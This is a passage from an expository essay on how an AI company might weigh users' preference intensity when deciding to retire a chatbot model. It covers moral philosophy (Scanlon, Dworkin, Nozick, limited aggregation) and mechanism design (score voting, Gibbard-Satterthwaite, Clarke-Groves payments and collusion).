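Each model wins on at least one scale, even though people's preferences stay the same. Picking a scale after seeing the results would be a mistake, because anyone who wanted a particular model could find a respectable scale on which it wins.

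Equal ranges also make the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose the company adds a model D, which Ines and Jonas like as little as their current worst option and Mei dislikes so much that she would pay $10 to have C instead. Mei's scale now runs from A down to D, so her values become 1 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.5 for C. The totals are 1.95 for A, 1.95 for B and 2.00 for C, so adding a model that nobody wants has changed the winner from A to C. A company that chooses which options appear in a survey can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

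The three equalizing rules have a more basic problem when there are only two options, such as keeping a model or retiring it, because they all reduce to a head count. With equal ranges, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, whether they would lose an hour's amusement or their livelihood. Equal variance turns every preference into +1 and −1, and with equal credit budgets each person puts all 100 credits on the option they prefer. Money is the only one of the four scales that still reflects how strongly people care, but it also reflects how wealthy they are.

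To measure how strongly people care without using money, a company has to spread each person's scale or budget over several decisions, so that people can trade influence on matters they care little about for influence on those they care about more. This method no longer assumes that everyone has the same stake in a single decision, but it does assume that everyone has the same stake in the whole set. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work would still receive the same 100 credits as someone who opens it twice a year.

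## Whether a stronger preference should count for more

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large that strongly prefers another. Majority rule gives the first group its way. Dahl expected that even people who find the rule reasonable when both sides care equally might find this result intolerable, and wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, he considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem.

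Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, objected that Dahl gave no ethical reason for siding with the minority, only a concern for stability. In their example, two couples are deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and cares enormously about staying in to talk. Letting him choose seems fairer and is also less likely to cause a quarrel, but these are different reasons. A company that keeps a product because its admirers would cancel their subscriptions or complain to the press is avoiding a quarrel, and a policy of avoiding quarrels favors whoever can cause the most trouble. Kendall and Carey thought that a political system should try to keep people's cooperation, but they denied that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. The claim that fairness also favors Mr. Smith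 therefore needs a separate argument.

### The argument from interests

The usual argument has three premises:

1. A decision should serve the interests of the people it affects.
2. The stronger a person's preference, the larger the interest that person has at stake.
3. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.

If all three are true, a head count is unfair because it gives the same weight to people whose interests are very unequal. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a community voting on a park that would be worth $100 to each of 10,000 people and cost each of 11,000 others $2. The majority blocks the park, and the community misses out on a net gain of $978,000.

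Another of their examples hardly needs comparisons between people. Suppose three people vote on a series of projects, each of which leaves two of them 100 better off and the third 300 worse off, and they take turns losing. Each project passes two to one, and after three projects everyone is 100 worse off. All three would have done better under a rule that accounted for the size of losses, and nobody has to know whether one person's 300 is larger than another's. The example depends on taking turns, because if the same person lost every time, the other two would have no selfish reason to change the rule.

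Someone could also accept all three premises of the argument and still object to the utilitarian sum. Giving equal interests equal weight means that a company can't discount Dana's loss just because it is hers. It doesn't follow that a loss ten times as large counts ten times as much, or that many small losses add up to a large one.

Even the claim that decisions should serve people's interests has exceptions. Whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels about it. A company that has promised to keep a product has a reason to keep it even if breaking the promise would make its customers slightly better off overall. Some strong preferences also concern other people's lives. Someone who finds AI companions degrading may care intensely that nobody uses one, even though strangers' private use doesn't affect them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin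 called such preferences external, and argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting them gives people a say over others' lives as well as their own. Someone who thinks stronger preferences should count for more can leave external ones out. But it isn't always clear which preferences are external. A parent who objects to a child's chatbot, for example, has an interest of their own in how the child is doing.

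### Strong desires and urgent needs

People can badly want something that would do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing they are incompatible. Philosophers who think a person's good depends on what the person wants usually reply that they mean what the person would want if well informed. For an AI company, this means telling users what a replacement model can do before asking how much they would miss the old one.

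In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) raised an objection that better information doesn't answer. He imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may be well informed and sincere. Scanlon allowed that others might owe him some help, but denied that his claim to help with the monument is as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if the monument matters more to him. He called the strength of such claims their urgency. He called a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise, and he thought that we use an objective one in practice. Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, takes Scanlon to mean that an interest is urgent to the extent that its effect on someone's well-being changes what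 support others owe them.

The example is convincing partly because the man may believe that he owes the monument to his god, and may not think it is good for him. Kendall and Carey describe a man who longs to disappear with his paycheck but goes home to his family out of a sense of duty, and they object to saying that he prefers to go home. What people will sacrifice for something shows how important they think it is, which often differs from how much they would gain from it.

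Suppose one person would pay $500 a month to finish an elaborate fictional world with an older model, and another would pay $50 because no other model reliably understands their impaired speech. The first person has ten times as much at stake on a subjective standard, but on Scanlon's view the second probably has the stronger claim, even if both had the same income.

John Rawls held a similar view, writing that desires "are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice". The collection *Preferences* opens by quoting that remark and then William James, who took the opposite view and suggested that any demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake. People who would give stronger preferences more weight can still explain why food seems more urgent than a monument. Nearly everyone needs food, hunger is easy to verify, and a policy of funding monuments would attract people who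 exaggerate their devotion. A government that cared only about satisfying strong preferences might therefore still choose to supply food. An objective standard also requires somebody to decide which interests are important, and Scanlon found the reasons for using one inconclusive and possibly circular.

Asking for help also differs from asking to be left alone. If the man had already built his monument and a highway department wanted to demolish it, his devotion would surely matter more than it did when he was asking strangers to help him build it. Scanlon's example is therefore stronger evidence about what a company has to build for people than about what it may take away. Model retirement falls between the two, because users would lose something they already have, but they can keep it only if the company keeps paying to run it.

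### The utility monster

Suppose an analyst has solved these problems, and every number measures a real interest in a common unit. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that adding them up could still be wrong. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from anything people give it than they lose by giving it up. Maximizing total utility would require everyone to sacrifice everything to the monster. Harsanyi's reply to the Brahmin doesn't work here, because the monster has a greater capacity by definition.

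The usual response to the utility monster is that no such person exists. Most people benefit less from each additional dollar or hour, so spreading resources around normally produces more total benefit than giving them all to one person. In a survey about chatbots, a report of an enormous loss is more likely to be a typing error, a protest or an exaggeration than evidence of a utility monster. This is a good reason to verify extreme answers, but it does not explain why people should defer to a real utility monster if one existed.

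Another response is to give large gains and losses less than proportional weight. Suppose retiring a model would set one user back 10,000 units and give 999 others 5 units each, or 4,995 in total. An ordinary sum favors keeping the model. If the analyst adds up the square root of each gain or loss instead, the one user's loss counts as 100 and the others' gains count as about 2,234, which favors retiring it. But the same formula shrinks the loss of someone in agony just as much, so trivial benefits can outweigh it more easily.

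Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, avoids this problem. It gives less weight to a utility monster that is already ecstatic and more to a person whom the loss would leave desperate. To apply it, a company would need to know how well users' lives are going, which a measure of preference intensity doesn't include.

### Expensive tastes

Dworkin raised a different objection in "What is Equality?" (1981). He imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and is then less satisfied than his neighbors on the same income. A government that wanted everyone to be equally satisfied would have to take money from the neighbors and give it to Louis, which seems unfair to them. Maximizing a utilitarian sum would favor Louis less, because a dollar spent on him produces less satisfaction than a dollar spent on someone else. But his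 disappointment would still count in full, regardless of how he acquired the taste.

Dworkin thought that people should generally bear the cost of their own tastes. He made an exception for cravings, which people wish they didn't have. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that this should depend on whether people are responsible for the taste, since someone whose upbringing left them unable to enjoy cheap things is unlucky. As Knight (2009) notes, Cohen later modified this position. He came to think that people could have a claim even for a taste they had chosen to develop, if it reflected their considered judgment about what is valuable.

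How expensive a taste is also depends on what other people like. Suppose a model costs $10 million a year to keep running, apart from the cost of answering each request. That is $1 per user if it has 10 million users, but $100 per user if it has 100,000. Those 100,000 may have the same taste they had when the model was popular, and it has become expensive only because the others left. Many of GPT-4o's users also first encountered it as the default on ChatGPT, and did not deliberately cultivate an expensive taste as Louis did.

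A company could let people keep an old model if together they pay what it costs. Nobody else would then subsidize their taste, which meets Dworkin's objection. Cohen would probably still object on behalf of people who can't afford $100 and did nothing to make the model unpopular.

### Many small benefits against one grave harm

Strong preferences can lose in a utilitarian sum too, if enough people have weak ones on the other side. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, his hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. If an hour of his pain is as bad as a million viewers each missing 15 minutes, a utilitarian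 would leave him there whenever more than a million people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however large the audience, because missing part of a match isn't as bad for any one viewer as the shocks are for Jones.

In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted, not entirely seriously, that most people share this conviction. One reader commented that the example is unfair to the viewers in a subtler way, because rescue saves Jones from harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. That difference disappears if each viewer gets a mild headache. Most people would probably still refuse to let someone die to prevent headaches, but many of them would let one person die to save a very large number from paralysis.

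Limited aggregation holds that both reactions are correct. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) calls one version of this view Aggregate Relevant Claims. In this version, a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. The decision-maker discards irrelevant claims and picks the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

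*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for which claims are relevant. A weaker claim is relevant if someone who imagined having it, with as much concern for themselves as morality permits, could reasonably put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A person may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches counts against a death. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% gave both of these answers. Only 4.1% thought that enough headaches could also outweigh a death, and 31.2% thought that neither could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

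Voorhoeve finds some support in public reactions to an Oregon policy proposal. In 1990, state officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and recommended capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis. The proposal caused outrage. Daniel Hausman objects that health systems spend money on minor ailments all the time without much protest. Voorhoeve replies that a few colds turn into life-threatening lung infections, and that people may be willing to fund a public system more generously if it also treats small complaints, in which case treating them doesn't take money from patients with grave illnesses.

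Under this view, if retiring a model would bring trivial gains to other users and a grave loss to somebody, the gains in effect count for nothing, so the minority no longer needs a ratio of 999 to 1. If the worst loss is the inconvenience of learning a new model, ordinary small gains are close enough in size to count, and the original threshold applies again.

One objection to limited aggregation is that options nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose we can save either 1,000 people from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, and that the billion fingers outweigh the paraplegia. Now add the option of saving one person from death. Lost fingers are too minor to count against a death, but 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh it. The right choice changes from fingers to paraplegia, although the person facing death isn't saved either way. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may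 decline to take in an asylum seeker and keep your spare room empty. If an old friend you promised a stay then asks for the room, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker. The comparison shows that such reversals aren't always irrational. It is less reassuring when a company draws up the list of options, because the company could influence the outcome by including one it never intends to choose.

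In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) identifies a more serious problem, which arises when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. To be relevant, a claim has to be close in strength to the strongest claim, but that could mean the strongest on the other side or the strongest on either side. Tomlin argues that both readings have seriously counterintuitive results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a death counts as 95, a severe impairment as 10 and a mild one as 1.1, and that mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death.

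- **Strongest on the other side.** Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, by 100 to 95. Now add ten people with mild impairments to each side. The ten who join the dying person count, because they compete with severe impairments. The other ten compete with a death and don't count. The dying person's side now wins by 106 to 100, even though both sides gained identical people.
- **Strongest anywhere.** Two hundred mild impairments outweigh 15 severe ones, by 220 to 150. Then someone on the winning side turns out to be dying. The mild impairments no longer count, and the side loses by 150 to 95 because one of its members is worse off than anyone had realized.

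Decisions about AI models nearly always involve strong claims from a few people and weaker claims from many, on both sides. A few people may depend on an old model and many more may be mildly fond of it, but retiring it may spare a few people serious harm and slightly improve the service for millions.

Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation also gives unacceptable answers when there is risk or decisions come one after another. Wu replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) that the conflict doesn't depend on risk and comes from doubtful principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Horton also poses what he calls a fatal dilemma. On some versions of the view, two groups that each lose to a rival group can win if they are combined and their rivals are combined too. Hart denies that this is fatal in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. But a company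 that accepted such a version might retire two models if it considered them separately and keep both if it considered them together.

Limited aggregation is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a decision method. The Jones case shows that a large enough audience shouldn't automatically outweigh a grave harm, and a company can act on that by examining the worst individual losses before it adds up the effects on all users. But no version of limited aggregation so far gives a consistent way to decide mixed cases.

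### Preferences that a product helped to create

Louis cultivated his own tastes, but a chatbot's developer chooses the warmth, memory and conversational style that make people attached to it. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about GPT-4o, said that socially ostracized or neurodivergent users could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that for some users, losing it could resemble losing a close friend. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, pointed out that people also grow attached to cars and houses.

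A company's role in creating a preference isn't enough to discredit it. People learn to love a language or an instrument from teachers, some of whom are paid. If a company discounted affection for an old model because the company's own design produced it, it would also have to discount people's liking for the new model, which its defaults and advertising encouraged.

It matters more what kind of attachment a person has. An informed attachment is one that someone still endorses when they know what the product is, how the company designed it and what else is available. Habit makes the familiar product feel better mainly because using something else takes effort at first. Dependence means that a person finds it hard to stop even though the product is making their life worse, or they wish they wanted it less. Suppose three users each say that losing a model would cost them the equivalent of $30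 a month. Over three years, the same answer could stand for very different losses:

| Reason for the $30 | What happens after retirement | Total over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Informed attachment | Loses $30 worth every month | $1,080 loss |
| Habit | Loses $30, $20 and $10 worth, then nothing | $60 loss |
| Dependence | Loses $30 worth for three months, then gains $10 worth every month | $240 gain |

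The amounts are hypothetical, and real people often have a mixture of all three. Dependence might never end, or a person might replace the chatbot with something worse. Even when dependence does end, the person is still harmed during the first three months, which is a reason to withdraw a model gradually and offer support.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in "Laundering Preferences" (1986) that a decision procedure may leave out some preferences before adding up the rest. People often have reason to want this, because they have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes. In a later defense of policies against smoking, Goodin asked whether a preference is relevant to the decision, whether it is settled, whether the person prefers to have it, and whether it is the person's own. An informed attachment to a chatbot would pass all four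 tests, but dependence on one would often fail the third, because the person would rather not be dependent.

Laundering preferences, or filtering some out before they are counted, is open to the charge of paternalism because it replaces people's judgment about their own lives with somebody else's. An AI company is poorly placed to do this, since it could call users' attachment to a model "loyalty" when it brings in subscriptions and "dependence" when the model becomes expensive to run. Prejudice can also affect the decision. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening is more likely to be called dependent than a programmer who can't work without one.

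Goodin's strongest answer is that the standard comes from the people themselves. If a user says, when calm and well informed, that they wish they used a chatbot less, discounting their wish to keep it respects their judgment. This answer doesn't cover people who are dependent on a chatbot and content to be. Overriding their preference requires evidence of serious harm, not just a general opinion that friendship with software is unhealthy.

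Both extremes also give companies bad incentives. Always counting attachment in full makes the case for keeping a product strongest when the product is most painful to leave. If attachment never counts, a company can encourage it for profit and owe users nothing when the product ends. It would be better for a company that deliberately encouraged an attachment to bear more of the cost, for example by paying for a longer transition, even when that attachment is a poor reason to keep the product forever.

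### What a developer would need to find out

A developer who accepts the argument from interests as it stands needs little more than a good measure of how strongly users hold their preferences. The developer would have to make sure that users know about the alternatives, and separate what users want for themselves from what they want for other people.

Applying Scanlon's view requires knowing what people use a model for and what would happen to them without it. Two users who name the same price would need different treatment if one would lose a hobby and the other a means of communication. A prioritarian would also ask how well off each user already is. On Dworkin's objection, the cost of continuing to offer the model matters too, including how much of it other users would bear. Cohen replies that it also matters whether people had any real choice about acquiring the taste.

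Averages aren't enough to apply limited aggregation. The developer needs to know the largest losses on each side, including harms that retiring the product would prevent, and whether the small gains are trivial next to them. To apply Goodin's tests, it would have to ask users whether they are glad that they want the product, and ask again some months later, ideally after a break from using it.

Much of this information is private, and a company shouldn't read millions of intimate conversations to get it. It could invite the users who report the largest losses to explain them to an independent reviewer. It could also interview a random sample of everyone else, since people in the most trouble may not answer a survey.

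## Why people exaggerate, and payments that make honesty pay

Once a company announces that it will act on how strongly users say they feel, every user has a reason to exaggerate. Economists have known since the 1970s how to remove that incentive for a single decision, but their method requires people to pay money, and two users can defeat it by coordinating their answers.

### Score voting

In score voting, each user rates every option on the same scale, here from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose a company asks users whether to keep or retire a model. Dana's honest scores are 7 for keeping it and 4 for retiring it, and the other users' scores add up to 20 for keeping it and 25 for retiring it. If Dana reports her honest scores, retirement wins by 29 to 27. If she exaggerates and reports 10 and 0, the model stays, by 30 to 25.

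With two options, Dana can't lose by exaggerating this way, because only the gap between her two scores affects the result, and a wider gap can only help the option she prefers. Everyone who sees this will report 10 and 0, whether they care slightly or enormously. If all users do so, each option's total is ten times the number of users who prefer it.

Exaggeration can do more harm when only some people do it. Suppose 60 users prefer retirement by 3 points and 30 prefer keeping the model by 3 points. Honest scores favor retirement by 180 to 90, but if only the 30 exaggerate, each claiming a preference of 10 points, they win by 300 to 180. The company would conclude that a minority cared intensely, when its members had only understood the voting rule better. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an extreme case on a scale from 0 to 100. If 98 people rate A one point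 above B, and one person gives A 0 and B 100, B wins by two points. That may be the right result if the one person has a hundred times as much at stake, but someone who prefers B by only one point would do best to submit the same ballot.

With three options, Dana also has to score the one in the middle. Say she values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, so she gives A 10 points and C none. Her score for B matters only if B is nearly tied with one of the others. An extra point for B could cost her 4 by making B beat A, or gain her 6 by making B beat C. If p is the chance that one point tips a contest between A and B, and q is the chance that it tips one between B and C, each extra point is worth on average:

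6q − 4p

In a large election, one person's ballot has almost no effect on p and q, so every extra point is worth the same. Dana should therefore give B 10 points if that value is positive and 0 if it is negative.

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved a general version of this for rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it favors some options over others and no mixture of the other allowed ballots could reproduce it. In large elections, two rules have equivalent equilibria if their extremal ballots are the same apart from a change of scale. Score voting, however many grades its scale has, is therefore equivalent to approval voting, in which people accept or reject each option. Giving people a fixed number of points to divide among the options in one election is no better, because strategic voters put all their points on one option.

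Dana's ballot still carries some information about strength of preference. Whether she gives B full marks depends partly on the 6 and the 4, which are differences in how much she likes the options. In *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, Durand, Macé and Núñez found that in some stable equilibria of three-candidate elections, people's best ballots depend only on how they rank the candidates, but in others they also depend on strength of preference. Even then, Dana's ballot compares her own preferences with one another and doesn't show whether she cares more than somebody else.

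In small groups, extreme scores can be a mistake. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, describes a voter who values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0. On a ten-point scale, everyone else's totals for A, B and C are either 10, 11 and 10 or 0, 11 and 12, and the voter doesn't know which. Giving B 0 points elects A in the first case and C in the second, while giving B 10 points elects B in both. An honest score of 5 elects A in the first case and B in the second. If the cases are equally likely, the honest score gives the voter an average value of 7.5, compared with 5 for either extreme. But the honest score isn't always best, even when extreme scores are bad. In another example, which Smith simulated 25 million times, a voter who valued the middle option at 0.83 out of 1 did best by giving it about 0.58.

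In a field study, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020, *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*) found that real voters' grades also depended on the scale they were given. A company that replaced a 0–10 scale with a −5 to +5 scale might therefore change the result even if nobody had changed their mind.

### A single decision without payments

For a single yes-or-no decision without payments, no strategyproof rule can take into account how strongly people hold their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their own preferences, for example by exaggerating them.

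Suppose Dana wants to keep the model, and everyone else's reports are fixed. If the company would keep it when she reports a strength of 8 but retire it when she reports 3, the rule isn't strategyproof, because she would gain by reporting 8 when her true strength is 3. A strategyproof rule must therefore produce the same decision for every strength Dana could report in favor of keeping the model, and the same is true for every other user. Changing the reported strengths one person at a time then never changes the decision, so it can depend only on who is for and who is against. Adding chance doesn't help, because Dana would report whichever strength made keeping the model most likely.

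The company can still give some people more weight, as long as the weight doesn't depend on how strongly they say they feel. It can also set the threshold for a vote by using what it already knows about average stakes. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, set out the formula for a group whose members look alike in advance. If L is the average loss of those who oppose a change and G is the average gain of those who want it, the change should go ahead only if the share in favor is more than:

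L / (L + G)

This is the earlier break-even condition expressed as a voting threshold. If opponents of retirement lose 9 times as much on average as supporters gain, retirement needs more than 90% support. Each user now only votes yes or no, and has no reason to lie. But the averages must be estimated beforehand, and if they come from a survey, people who know its purpose have a reason to exaggerate their answers.

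A weaker requirement is that honesty be each voter's best choice on average, provided everyone else is honest. Azrieli and colleagues proved that when there are only two voters and the rule must treat them alike, no rule does better than a threshold vote. With three or more, they found cases in which a rule that uses strength of preference does better. In one of them, two people are each about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while a third almost always gains or loses 1. The best head count requires unanimity and produces an average total gain of 2.625. A rule that uses strength can also approve the reform when the first two gain 10 and the third loses 1, which raises the average to 5.

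The third person could block the reform by falsely claiming that they would lose 100. To remove that temptation, the rule has to approve the reform when all three report losing 100, which almost never happens if they are honest. A company would have trouble defending this rule to its users. The rule also works only if everyone knows how likely each person is to have large or small stakes.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) proves a broader result under the same weaker requirement. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would make somebody better off on average without making anyone worse off. Without payments, the only efficient rule that keeps people honest is a dictatorship, in which one person gets their favorite every time. The proof relies on the same incentive to exaggerate that exists in score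 voting. Every efficient rule maximizes a weighted sum of people's reported values, and anyone with half the weight or less can gain by giving their favorite the highest possible value and their least favorite the lowest.

### Three or more options

A majority vote between two options does not record how strongly people feel, but it gives them no reason to lie about which option they prefer. With three or more options, they may have a reason to lie about their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975), applies to rules that use people's rankings to choose one winner. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning no one can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always determines the winner.

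Suppose seven users each vote for one of three models, A, B or C, and ties go to A, the oldest. Three vote for A and three for B. The last user likes C best, then B, then A. If that user votes honestly for C, A wins the tie, but if they vote for B, B wins four to three. The theorem implies that every nondictatorial way of counting rankings has some situation like this. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise, or whether users would know enough about other people's votes to take advantage of them.

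Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategyproof and treats everyone equally. But it would let a group of 0.1% of users decide one time in a thousand, however much they cared. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) considers a class of random rules that can select several options at once. With four or more options, every rule in that class that is strategyproof and respects unanimous preferences works by drawing one or two people at random and selecting their favorites.

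### Making people pay for changing the outcome

Payments help by making exaggeration costly. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is best because, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, people's own figures don't set the price. Edward Clarke applied a similar idea to public decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves generalized it. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace this history in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* and argue that the common principle is to charge people for the effect of their actions on everyone else.

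The result is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Clarke's version, also called the pivot mechanism, has four steps:

1. Each user reports how much money keeping the model is worth to them, with a minus sign if they would rather lose it.
2. The company adds up the reports and keeps the model if the total is positive.
3. For each user, the company recalculates the total without that person's report. Someone whose report changes the outcome is pivotal.
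4. A pivotal user pays the net amount that the others lose, according to their own reports, because the outcome changed. Everyone else pays nothing.

Suppose keeping a model is worth $30 to Dana. Viktor and Ruth would get faster answers from newer models if the company retired it, so keeping it is worth −$10 to Viktor and −$15 to Ruth. The total is +$5, so the company keeps the model.

| User | Report | Total without this user | Decision without this user | Payment |
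|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +$30 | −$25 | Retire | $25 |
| Viktor | −$10 | +$15 | Keep | $0 |
| Ruth | −$15 | +$20 | Keep | $0 |

Dana is pivotal, so she pays $25 for something worth $30 to her and comes out $5 ahead. Reporting $1,000 would not have changed her payment, and reporting $20 would have lost her the model and the $5 gain. If the model were worth only $20 to her, claiming $30 would have made her pay $25 for it. Ruth could get the model retired by reporting a loss of more than $20, but she would then pay $20 to avoid a loss of $15.

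Honesty is Dana's best strategy whatever the others report, even if they lie. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Let v be her true value for keeping the model and S the total of everyone else's reports. If S is negative, she gets v and pays −S when the model is kept, so she wants to keep it only if v + S is positive. If S is positive, she pays S when the model is removed, so she wants to keep it only if v is greater than −S, which is the same condition. The company keeps the model exactly when her report plus S is positive, so reporting v gets her the better result in both cases.

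Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, also worked through an example with three options:

| Voter | A | B | C | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $20 | $0 | $30 |
| 2 | $0 | $60 | $20 | $0 |
| 3 | $40 | $0 | $50 | $30 |
| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 | |

Majority voting would produce a cycle here, since two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A has the highest total. Without the first voter, C would have won by $70 to A's $40, so that voter pays the $30 difference. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people could have any preferences over the possible results. Here a result includes each person's payment, and preferences are restricted: everyone prefers to pay less and values the options in money.

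Tideman tried the process on decisions in a college fraternity. According to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, about 10% of the decisions differed from those plain voting would have produced. By members' own valuations, their benefits rose by about 2.25%, but the payments came to 3.04%. The process therefore left members worse off overall if nobody benefited from the money. The figures may also reflect collusion that Tideman could not detect.

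### Where the money goes

If the company divides Dana's $25 equally among the three users, Viktor and Ruth gain by exaggerating their losses, because that raises her payment. If Ruth claims a loss of $19 instead of $15, the company still keeps the model, but Dana's payment rises to $29 and Ruth's share from $8.33 to $9.67. Viktor can get the same increase by claiming a loss of $14. If both exaggerate, the reported losses add up to $33 and the company retires a model that was worth keeping.

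No choice of payments avoids the problem completely. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that any rule that always picks the option with the highest total and makes honesty a dominant strategy must use payments of the type Groves described. Mark Walker showed in 1980 that no such rule can guarantee that the money paid in will equal the money paid out.

Tideman and Tullock recommended wasting the money or giving it to people who had no vote. They also suggested that pairs of communities exchange what they collected. An AI company could do this with two groups of users who vote on different products, as long as nobody belongs to both. The company shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from holding votes on closely contested questions.

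Martin Bailey proposed in 1997 refunding each person a fraction of what the company would have collected without them. People can't influence their own refund, so they have no new reason to lie. For three users, Bailey's fraction is one quarter. Without Viktor, Dana would have paid $15, so Viktor gets $3.75. Without Ruth, Dana would have paid $10, so Ruth gets $2.50. Dana gets nothing, because neither of the others would have paid anything without her. The company returns $6.25 of the $25. Tideman and Plassmann note that this method usually leaves some money over or produces a small deficit.

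In a large group, the charges total much less. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans used the process to set the annual federal budget, all the charges for influencing it would add up to about $2,000. But people who almost certainly won't affect the result have hardly any reason to work out what it is worth to them.

Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published the expected externality mechanism in 1979. It balances the budget by charging people for the likely effects of their reports instead of the actual ones. Suppose the company thinks that the other users' reports are equally likely to add up to anything from −$50 to +$50. Dana's report of $30 then has a 30% chance of changing the outcome, and would cost the others $15 on average if it did. She pays 30% of $15, or $4.50, whether or not her report changes the outcome. The company can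 give this money to the other users because their reports don't affect how much she pays.

Dana's charge grows with the square of her report, an idea that quadratic voting later simplified. But Dana now does best by reporting honestly only if the others are honest and she agrees with the company about what they are likely to report. If she thinks the range is −$100 to +$100, she expects each extra dollar to be half as likely to change the decision as the company assumes, and she does best by reporting only $15. Users who cared equally would have different amounts of influence if they had different guesses about one another.

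### Wealth and compensation

The mechanism makes people honest about how much they would pay, which depends on how much money they have. If Dana cared just as much but had a third of the income, she might pay only $10 to keep the model. The total would then be −$15, and the company would retire it.

A company that knew everyone's income could correct for this. It could count each of Dana's dollars three times, so her $10 counted as $30, and charge her a third of the $25 that the others lose. She would pay $8.33 for something worth $10 to her, and answering honestly would still be her best choice. But users would have a reason to understate their incomes. Equal budgets of voice credits would remove the advantage of wealth, but they show how strongly people care about one decision only if people can also spend the credits on others.

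The mechanism also doesn't compensate Viktor and Ruth for the $25 they lose between them, because offering to cover their losses would encourage them to claim larger ones. Tideman and Tullock considered a vote to demolish someone's house and replace it with a park. The owner would lose the house if others reported a gain greater than the owner's loss, so Tideman and Tullock expected people to want constitutional limits on which proposals could come to a vote. Dana's case is milder, but she still has to pay $25 to keep a model she already had.

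### Two people who agree to lie

Suppose Viktor and Ruth agree to report −$100 each. The total becomes −$170, and the company retires the model. Removing just one of their reports would still leave a total of −$70, so neither is pivotal and neither pays. They have avoided losses of $25, while Dana has lost $30.

Lying helps each of them only if the other lies too. If only Ruth reported −$100, she would be pivotal and would pay $20 to avoid a loss of $15. But once both have agreed to lie, neither can gain by reporting truthfully instead, so they don't need a contract or a threat to enforce the agreement.

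A larger group of honest users offers little protection. Suppose 1,000 people would each lose $10 if the company kept a model, and two people would each gain $1. If those two each report $10,001, the company keeps the model and nobody pays anything. The two risk a loss only if somebody else exaggerates too. If the opposing reports added up to $15,000 instead of $10,000, both would be pivotal and would each pay $4,999 for a benefit of $1.

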